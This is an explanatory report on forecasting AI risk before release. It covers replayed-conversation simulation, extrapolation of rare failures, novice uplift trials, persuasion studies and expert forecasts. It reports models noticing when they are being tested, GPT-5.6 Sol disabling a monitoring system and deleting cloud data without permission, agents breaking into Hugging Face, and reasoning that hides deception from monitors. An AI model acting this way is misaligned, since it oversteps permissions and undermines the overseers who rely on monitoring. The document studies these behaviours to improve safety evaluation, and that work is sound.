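Tests built from real conversations are much harder for a model to recognise than traditional tests. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests. The traditional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

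GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how someone might be grading or monitoring it in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was close to the rate in real ones. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one person replied that models get suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which also happens in real use.

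The advantage looks smaller for newer models doing longer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of coding work in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks. The figure was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Flaws in the simulation probably explain part of the difference. Astra may also be more prone to suspect a test in general, in which case it would do so in real use too.

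### Coding agents and simulated tools

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or contact other computers. A replay of the task needs tools to be useful, but giving an unreleased model real ones could be dangerous, since it might delete the data or leak the secrets that the researchers were worried about.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI's own staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated version of each task and tried to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it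 had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce.

Both the judge and the simulator were GPT-5.4, and a more capable judge might have noticed more. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the model mistook simulated tasks for real ones about 42% of the time, which is still fairly close to guessing.

OpenAI has since used the method before several releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things in coding work that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without permission. When staff started using the model, OpenAI's monitors recorded an increase of similar size. This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents, although OpenAI gives no exact figures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that many of the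 card's observations about the model's behaviour came from these simulations.

The card is dated 9 July 2026, two days before agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and another model began breaking into Hugging Face. The simulation had revealed the trait behind the attack, which OpenAI calls being overly persistent. But it had replayed ordinary coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, whereas the attack began in a cybersecurity test in which hundreds of agents shared a message board. Nothing in the old records resembled that situation, so replaying more of them would probably not have helped.

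OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks for Astra. Its monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down. The monitor also relied on the models' reasoning to judge misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did. Deleting someone's data is obvious from the action itself, so Astra probably did commit fewer of the worst violations, but the improvement in subtler kinds of deception is harder to trust.

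### Forecasts that nobody could check

The method's main advantage is that its forecasts can be proved wrong, but only if the developer checks them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts in April and warned that the method was still experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with what happened. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future.

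Instead, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, and found a median error of 1.2 times for harmful content and 1.5 times for dishonesty and similar behaviour. This is a useful check on how realistic the simulation is, but it can't show whether users changed what they asked for, because both halves of the comparison use the same requests.

No outside group seems to have repeated the study since June 2026. Only OpenAI has its users' private conversations, and other developers haven't published a comparable test using their own users' conversations. The evidence for the method therefore comes almost entirely from the company that invented it, though OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the failed comparison along with the successful ones.

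### What outside auditors can do

Outsiders can try the method on public conversations instead. The best-known collection, WildChat, contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by people in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

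That is surprisingly good for such old data. The method also worked fairly well when the grader couldn't see the models' private reasoning, which developers rarely share. In the categories that depend on reasoning, the average error rose only from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1.

WildChat works much less well for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled contain at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. In 2023, people could hardly have given ChatGPT long tasks such as spending an afternoon repairing a company's software.

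Auditors can also use the same conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes situations to provoke bad behaviour. The two rankings put the models in the same order in 53 of 55 pairs.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. The second would be a problem for anyone who relies on Petri to detect rare and dangerous behaviour. An auditor shouldn't treat a good WildChat score as evidence about dangerous capabilities until someone finds out which explanation is right.

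### Old requests and new uses

Deployment simulation works well for finding new behaviour in response to familiar requests. In calculator hacking, for example, GPT-5.1 faked a web search without being asked to. But the method reveals little about what happens when people start asking for something new, because the old conversations contain hardly any such requests.

Replaying old conversations gives the new model's p in the first section's formula (the chance that a relevant use goes wrong), but it keeps the old model's s (the share of uses that are relevant). If the new model is much better at something, s is likely to change.

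Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one of every 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, the user asks the model to move money between bank accounts. The old model was bad at this, so few people asked. The new model is good at it, but sends the money to the wrong place 5% of the time. After the release, people discover that it works, and the share of such requests grows a hundredfold.

| | Requests to move money | Chance that a request goes wrong | Failures per 100,000 conversations | Failures expected in a sample of 200,000 |
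|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation before release | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Real use some months later | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5 | 10 |

The simulation would contain about two requests to move money, with a 90% chance that both would go well. OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This failure is at first ten times rarer than that limit, but a few months later, with the same model, it is ten times more common than the limit.

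A bigger sample would help the researchers estimate the rate of very rare behaviour, but not predict what people will do. With 20 million conversations, they would see about ten failures and could estimate the rate quite well, at one in two million. That rate would apply to the old mix of requests, so their forecast would still be wrong by a factor of 100.

Use of a new ability could plausibly grow a hundredfold, given how fast Codex spread among people who aren't developers. Most categories of ordinary chat change far more slowly, which is presumably why changes in users' requests made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 only slightly less accurate.

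Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which a serious failure is likely, then correcting for the oversampling. This would help with rare failures in existing uses. But the correction multiplies the result by how common such conversations used to be, so it would reintroduce the old value of s.

For a new use, it would be better to estimate p separately and try several values of s. If researchers collected 1,000 requests to move money and 50 went wrong, they could report a failure rate of 5% per request. That would mean one failure in two million conversations at the current level of use, and one in 20,000 if use grows a hundredfold. Executives deciding whether to release the model would learn much more from those two numbers than from a single forecast close to zero.

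The researchers would first have to think of moving money, and replaying random conversations was supposed to make that unnecessary. Capability tests can help, because an ability that has improved sharply and that few people use is an obvious candidate to check. If the old conversations contain too few examples, testers will have to write some, and the model may recognise those as a test. OpenAI acknowledges that a test is most useful when it matches the mix and length of real tasks. It said so after incidents forced it to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks, and it used those incidents to write new tests.

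Developers can also keep measuring after release, counting requests as well as failures. In the example, a weekly sample of 200,000 conversations would contain about two requests to move money at first, and about 20 once use had grown tenfold. At that point the developer would expect to see only one failure that week, and could easily dismiss it as a fluke.

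## Extrapolating from small tests to rare behaviour at scale

Replaying old conversations can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, yet leading models answer billions of messages a day. In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast such behaviour from a test of a few hundred queries, even if the model passes all of them. They measure how close each query comes to causing a failure, track how much closer the worst queries come as the test grows, and extend that trend to the number of queries expected in real use.

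### Elicitation probability and three kinds of risk

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the 5,000th attempt. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model shows a given behaviour in a single answer to that query. Two queries that were each refused once look the same in a test record, even though p may be 1 in 50 for one and 1 in a billion for the other.

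Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without trying to jailbreak them. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomness on, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

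Anthropic used elicitation probabilities to forecast three risks:

- the worst query, meaning the highest p among n queries
- the share of queries whose p is above a threshold, such as those that work more than half the time
- the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An attacker who can reuse a prompt cares mostly about the worst query. If a single failure would be a disaster, the chance of at least one failure matters more than the worst query.

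### The Gumbel-tail method

Each query gets a score that rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities:

**score = −ln(−ln p)**

Let S(x) be the share of queries that score above x, which statisticians call the survival function. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the draws came from. For one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, S(x) shrinks exponentially at high scores, so its logarithm falls along a straight line:

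**ln S(x) ≈ ax + b, where a is negative**

Anthropic chose the Gumbel distribution by analogy with the way language models' errors shrink during training. This analogy justifies trying the distribution but doesn't prove that it fits.

Now let x be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(x) is 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −ln n, so:

**−ln n = ax + b, which gives x = −(ln n + b) ÷ a**

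Anthropic's paper has the first of these equations right but prints "log n − b" in the second, apparently a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct sign. Turning the score back into a probability produces a power law:

**−ln p = C × n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a)**

Because a is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p by the same fraction. Anthropic finds a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

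Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has a p of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 query has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the method assumes that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Number of queries | −ln p of the worst query | p of the worst query | Chance of at least one failure |
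|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% | 73% |

The last column counts only the riskiest 1% of queries. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but a million queries would probably produce at least one, even though the worst of them causes a failure only 6.5% of the time. By the same line, about one query in 2.4 billion would cause a failure more than half the time. With the sign as printed, the equation would give the worst of 10,000 queries a 99% chance of causing a failure instead of 0.2%.

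The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If p for the one-in-1,000 query were three times as high, the forecast for a million queries would rise from 6.5% to 19%. If p were a third as high, the forecast would drop to 1.4%. Fitting the line to ten queries instead of two helps, but the highest scores vary a lot from one test to the next.

### How the forecasts did in 2025

Anthropic tested the method on models from 2024, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, so the results are evidence about the method but only weak evidence about current models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model wrote up to 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores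 and estimates the extremes from its tail.

The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so these forecasts tend to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. Anthropic's summary for general readers gives only a more favourable figure, 86% within a factor of ten, which is for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

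The table converts the average errors into factors. The last row covers multiple-choice questions on whether a model would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere.

| What Anthropic forecast | Typical error, Gumbel-tail method | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous instructions | Factor of 50 | Factor of 240 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous instructions | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
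| At least one failure, dangerous instructions | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, misaligned choices | Factor of 11 | Factor of 12,500 |

A typical error of a factor of 50 seems high for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside that range must have been off by an average factor of more than 2,000. The probabilities were so small that even these errors were less than two percentage points on average, but a factor of 2,000 matters a great deal to someone planning for billions of queries.

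The baseline did worst at forecasting the share of queries above a threshold, because a modest underestimate of the most extreme scores leads to an enormous underestimate of how many queries exceed the threshold. Both methods used the same test data, so most of the accuracy came from an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because a computer can calculate that probability in a single step. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the true probability of a harmful answer is higher. Anthropic therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries per substance and 100 to 500 sampled answers to each query, and counted any answer that contained the keyword. The forecast for the worst query was typically off by a factor of only 1.5. When no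 test query produced the keyword more than half the time but a later query did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

For misaligned choices, the researchers wrote about 100,000 versions of the standing instructions a business might give the model, such as to act as a legal or medical assistant. On individual questions, the forecast of the worst version was off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When they averaged the model's choices over ten questions, the baseline did slightly better. Anthropic cautions that multiple-choice answers might not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended use. AISI's later replay of Mythos 5 supports that caution, because the model's answers didn't predict its actions.

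### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the same method on real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace such errors to two assumptions. One is that the line stays straight far beyond the test. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they approach a ceiling. Overestimates also occur, as when Schwarzer and Niekum scored other WildChat prompts for toxicity.

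The other assumption is that the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out worst. Even an unbiased random sample can miss them. Suppose one real query in 10,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a million real queries will contain about 100. If the test contains none, the line describes only the safer kinds, and the mistake can't be detected from the test results.

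Anthropic extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude in its experiments, and argued that forecasts for billions of queries would require "only" slightly more extrapolation on the same graph. The main objection to going further is that each additional order of magnitude is another chance to meet a kind of query that the test didn't contain. Even without new kinds of query, the error in one measured probability that made the earlier forecast range from 1.4% to 19% would make the forecast for a billion queries range from 17% to 72%.

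Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst cases follow the line. In two artificial settings, a password game and a maze with traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of about three. The models had at most 8 billion weights. As with any training against a score, a model may also learn to lower the score without becoming safer. Still, a predictable model would be valuable to a developer who has to make the same forecast repeatedly.

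Angell and colleagues improve a different part of the method, how p is measured. They push a model's internal activity towards harmful answers, then correct for how much more likely the push made each answer. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to get about the same estimates, and it doesn't require choosing one fixed sentence. It does require access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most leading models.

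Their results also show that rewording a request can greatly change p. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick anyone. For one request about making someone feel inferior, rewording raised p for Microsoft's Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, a 300-million-fold increase that a developer who tested only the original wording would have missed.

Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts of the worst case among unseen queries, but the test was fairly easy. They split 7,725 rewordings at random and used 30% to forecast the worst case in the other 70%. Every request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request appeared in both groups. The forecasts therefore covered new wordings but hardly any new requests.

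### Searching for rare failures instead

Extrapolation is meant to estimate how often a failure happens without causing it. Another approach is to cause the failure on purpose and then estimate how rare it would have been otherwise. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on tiny models with one to four layers. They tried to estimate how often random input would make a model produce a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To learn the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type, but they limited the methods they were comparing to 65,536 runs.

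The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the output and divides each one's weight by how much more likely the search made it. Suppose 20 of 10,000 searched inputs trigger the output, and each was 1,000 times as likely in the search as in the original distribution. The estimated rate is 20/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or two in a million. Extrapolating from the model's internal values was less accurate, but better than random sampling.

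Importance sampling's weakness is that someone has to find an input that produces the behaviour. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest outputs the search often finds nothing, so the estimate is zero. Another method, based on the model's internal values, avoids this but tends to overestimate. They developed a less biased method and found that the ranking of methods depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If underestimates are much worse than false alarms, the method that overestimates can be the better choice.

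All these experiments use very simple behaviour. Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, most of which no person would type. A developer who feared one particular token could just block it. In practice, people worry about an agent taking a long series of actions.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the models' replies. They start with random prompts, keep the fraction that produces the worst replies, look for variations that are at least as bad, and repeat. If they keep a tenth each time, the prompts that remain after four rounds represent about one in 10,000 of the original distribution. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate.

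The behaviour they measured in these two models was writing far too much, which wastes money but isn't catastrophic. Length also suits the method because it varies by degree, so there is always a slightly worse prompt to move towards. That isn't true of behaviour that either happens or doesn't, such as an agent breaking into a website. Their prompts were random strings, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how common the behaviour is in real use.

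### Finding out what a rare failure looks like

Even with a forecast that something will go wrong once in 100,000 answers, a developer needs examples of the failure to know what to fix. Those examples should resemble the failures that would really occur. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different methods can produce such examples.

A small model answered 20 real WildChat prompts 50 million times each, giving a billion answers. Simple text rules then labelled seven kinds of behaviour in them, such as swearing or slipping into Chinese. The labelled answers were used to make 21 tasks, with behaviour that occurs in anywhere from one in ten to one in 100,000 answers. Each task had real examples of the behaviour, so a method's examples could be compared with them to see how closely they matched.

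No method faithfully reproduced the model's natural behaviour while using little compute. Telling the model to swear takes little compute, but it produces swearing unlike what the model does unprompted, and using more compute to choose the instruction soon stops helping. Training the model on its own real examples works better, but it requires finding those examples first. This approach caught up with the low-compute methods only after about a million runs of the model, and on one swearing task a good result took 3.7 million.

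The methods that use little compute had the same problem on models about 35 times as large. All the methods did worse on two behaviours that were more serious and took an AI judge to recognise: encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body. This is also a problem for importance sampling, because Xun and colleagues found that methods with less faithful examples gave less accurate estimates of how often the behaviour occurs. Developers who ask a model to misbehave in order to study the result may be preparing for the wrong failures.

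### When use changes

Anthropic's method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately broke this assumption in their password game. They tested only the mildest attacks and forecast the others, and the typical error roughly doubled. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, because a couple of unusual queries among millions are enough to create the gap.

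A forecaster can allow for a limited change in the mix of queries. If queries at every high level of risk will be at most ten times as common in real use as in the test, the forecaster can forecast for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6.5%. But no multiple is large enough if a new product lets people do something that no test query involved. Forecasts of common behaviour from replayed conversations have the same weakness, but developers can measure the error in those forecasts soon after release.

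The method also assumes that attackers don't learn. In Anthropic's experiments, a model wrote each query without seeing the results of earlier ones. A real attacker who gets a promising answer will try small variations, and Angell and colleagues' rewordings suggest that this could raise p very quickly. An attacker can also repeat whichever query works best. In the worked example, the most effective of a million queries works 6.5% of the time, so 50 tries would give about a 97% chance of success. The forecast chance of at least one failure doesn't account for this repetition, or for people copying a published prompt.

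Like a written test, the method works only for failures that someone has thought to define. Importance sampling and the methods in *PosteriorBench* have the same limit, so none of these techniques replaces an open-ended search of transcripts.

Finally, the formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that uses are independent, which is wrong when agents influence one another, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. In principle, a developer could treat a whole group of agents as one query and let p be the chance that the group does something terrible. But about 1,200 agents used the message board before that attack, so testing 100 groups of that size, with 100 runs each to estimate p, would require 12 million agent runs. The smallest p the test could detect would be about one in 100.

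## Trials with people and expert forecasts of misuse

Extrapolation can estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer, but for some risks the harm depends on what a person manages to do with the answer. A model could correctly explain how to land an airliner, and most passengers who followed the explanation would probably still crash. To find out how much a model helps, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they achieve.

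### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, such as beginners, and assign them at random to two groups. One group gets AI models as well as the internet, and the other gets only the internet. If people could choose their group, the keenest might all pick the models, and the models would get the credit for their success. Both groups attempt the same task. If the real task would be dangerous, the researchers substitute a safe one that needs similar skills. They then compare the results:

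**uplift ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it**

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. A ratio of 3 could mean a rise from 20% to 60% or from 0.1% to 0.3%, so the success rates matter as well as the ratio.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory, run at the nonprofit Active Site. Two earlier laboratory trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had only eight and ten participants.

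Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Of the participants, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

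Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as theirs had.

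The results for partial progress differ slightly from the main result. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them more people got through in the AI group than in the comparison group. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

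AI helped far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies used several of the same models, so the age of the models can't explain much of the difference. Zhang also found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were apparently not getting all the help the models could provide.

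### What the result supports now

The laboratory trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about current models, because the newest models it tested came out in August 2025 and participants had them for only the last two weeks or so.

A recent reanalysis makes the result look even more dated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on one task that began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but according to the notebooks, only 29 made choices that could have worked. The others had often followed bad advice from a model.

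Twelve people completed that task. The success rate for the hands-on part would be 21% if 56 people had started correctly, but only 29 did, so it is 41%. Part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was therefore bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect a new trial could find more uplift. The uplift might still be small, since more than half of those who chose correctly failed anyway, and this was only one of the three core tasks.

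The 6.6% success rate without AI should stay useful longer, because it doesn't depend on the models. Experts used to disagree widely about how many novices could do such work unaided, but researchers will be able to compare the next trial's results with this known rate.

Newer evidence is limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from Reflection, an AI developer, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans on paper and did no laboratory work. The trial compared the company's new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3, and found no statistically significant difference. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

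Comparing Beam with another AI model, rather than with the internet, shows whether releasing it would add to an existing danger, which is reasonable for a developer to check before a release. But small additions accumulate. If each new model made people 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, every release would look harmless by this standard, yet eight releases would more than double the success rate.

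Laboratory trials are too slow to keep up with the models. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, one of its co-authors notes in reflections published by METR (2026). The trial took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million. The co-author proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still reliable. This would work for a model whose safeguards the developer can tighten later, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

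Nobody knows whether these trials overstate or understate the real danger. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to hide what they were doing. But a real attacker could practise for much longer than eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

A trial also measures AI's average effect on participants, but one person who succeeds can cause a catastrophe. If AI didn't help 99 people in 100 but made the other one dangerous, a trial with 77 people in the AI group would have little chance of detecting that effect.

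### Persuasion in tests and in ordinary use

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can safely measure the effect itself. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The models moved it by 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

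AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. After each conversation, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information the models provided. The models made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. The models' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

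These trials measure the effect of a conversation of about 14 minutes designed to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for their own purposes. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

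The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the single open conversation moved it by 21 (16.9 to 24.9). On a finer scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. (A standard deviation measures how much people's opinions vary.)

The covert effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to do so.

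The rest of the explanation becomes clearer if we separate reaching people from convincing them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use the same distinction. In simplified form:

**average effect = share of people who get the message × effect on those who get it**

The covert messages reached about 51% of people in their group and moved those people by about 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives roughly the 0.034 average effect that Velez and colleagues measured. If the covert messages had been as powerful as the open conversation, the average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18. Limited reach therefore explains only a factor of two in the gap between the covert and open results. The remaining factor of about five comes from the messages having less effect on the people they reached. Sentences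 about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

Timing somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people in the covert group who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who got the message was 0.14, still only two-fifths of the open conversation's effect.

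A developer who had tested only how persuasive its model could be would have overestimated this covert campaign's effect about tenfold. But the effect was small because of how the model was used, and the model still has the ability that produced the 21 points. A product that got people to talk about politics at length could use much more of that ability. Open persuasion is easier to notice, which may deter companies from trying it. Even the restrained version made users slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

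### What experts predicted

Researchers can't run a trial of an epidemic, so they ask people to forecast the worst kinds of misuse. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

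The median expert put it at 0.3%. When the experts supposed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the median rose to 1.5%. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

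Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%, which casts doubt on the idea that the risk had risen fivefold unnoticed. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the panels were different and the later definition of the disaster was slightly wider. Still, people may say that a milestone would alarm them and then find it less alarming once a model has reached it. It is hard to tell from the numbers whether that is sensible learning or complacency.

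Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the result of the Active Site trial before it was known. The table shows the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters in the first survey expected AI to pass the test later than it did, while those in the second expected AI to help novices more than it did. So even if we know that experts tend to be wrong about AI, we don't know in which direction to correct their estimates. The virologists overestimated the novices' success the most, but by their figures AI would raise it by only a third. That is closer to the actual ratio than the doubling that the superforecasters predicted.

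Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Combining adoption with harm per use

Forecasting total harm from a trial or test requires multiplying its harm rate by a forecast of relevant use.

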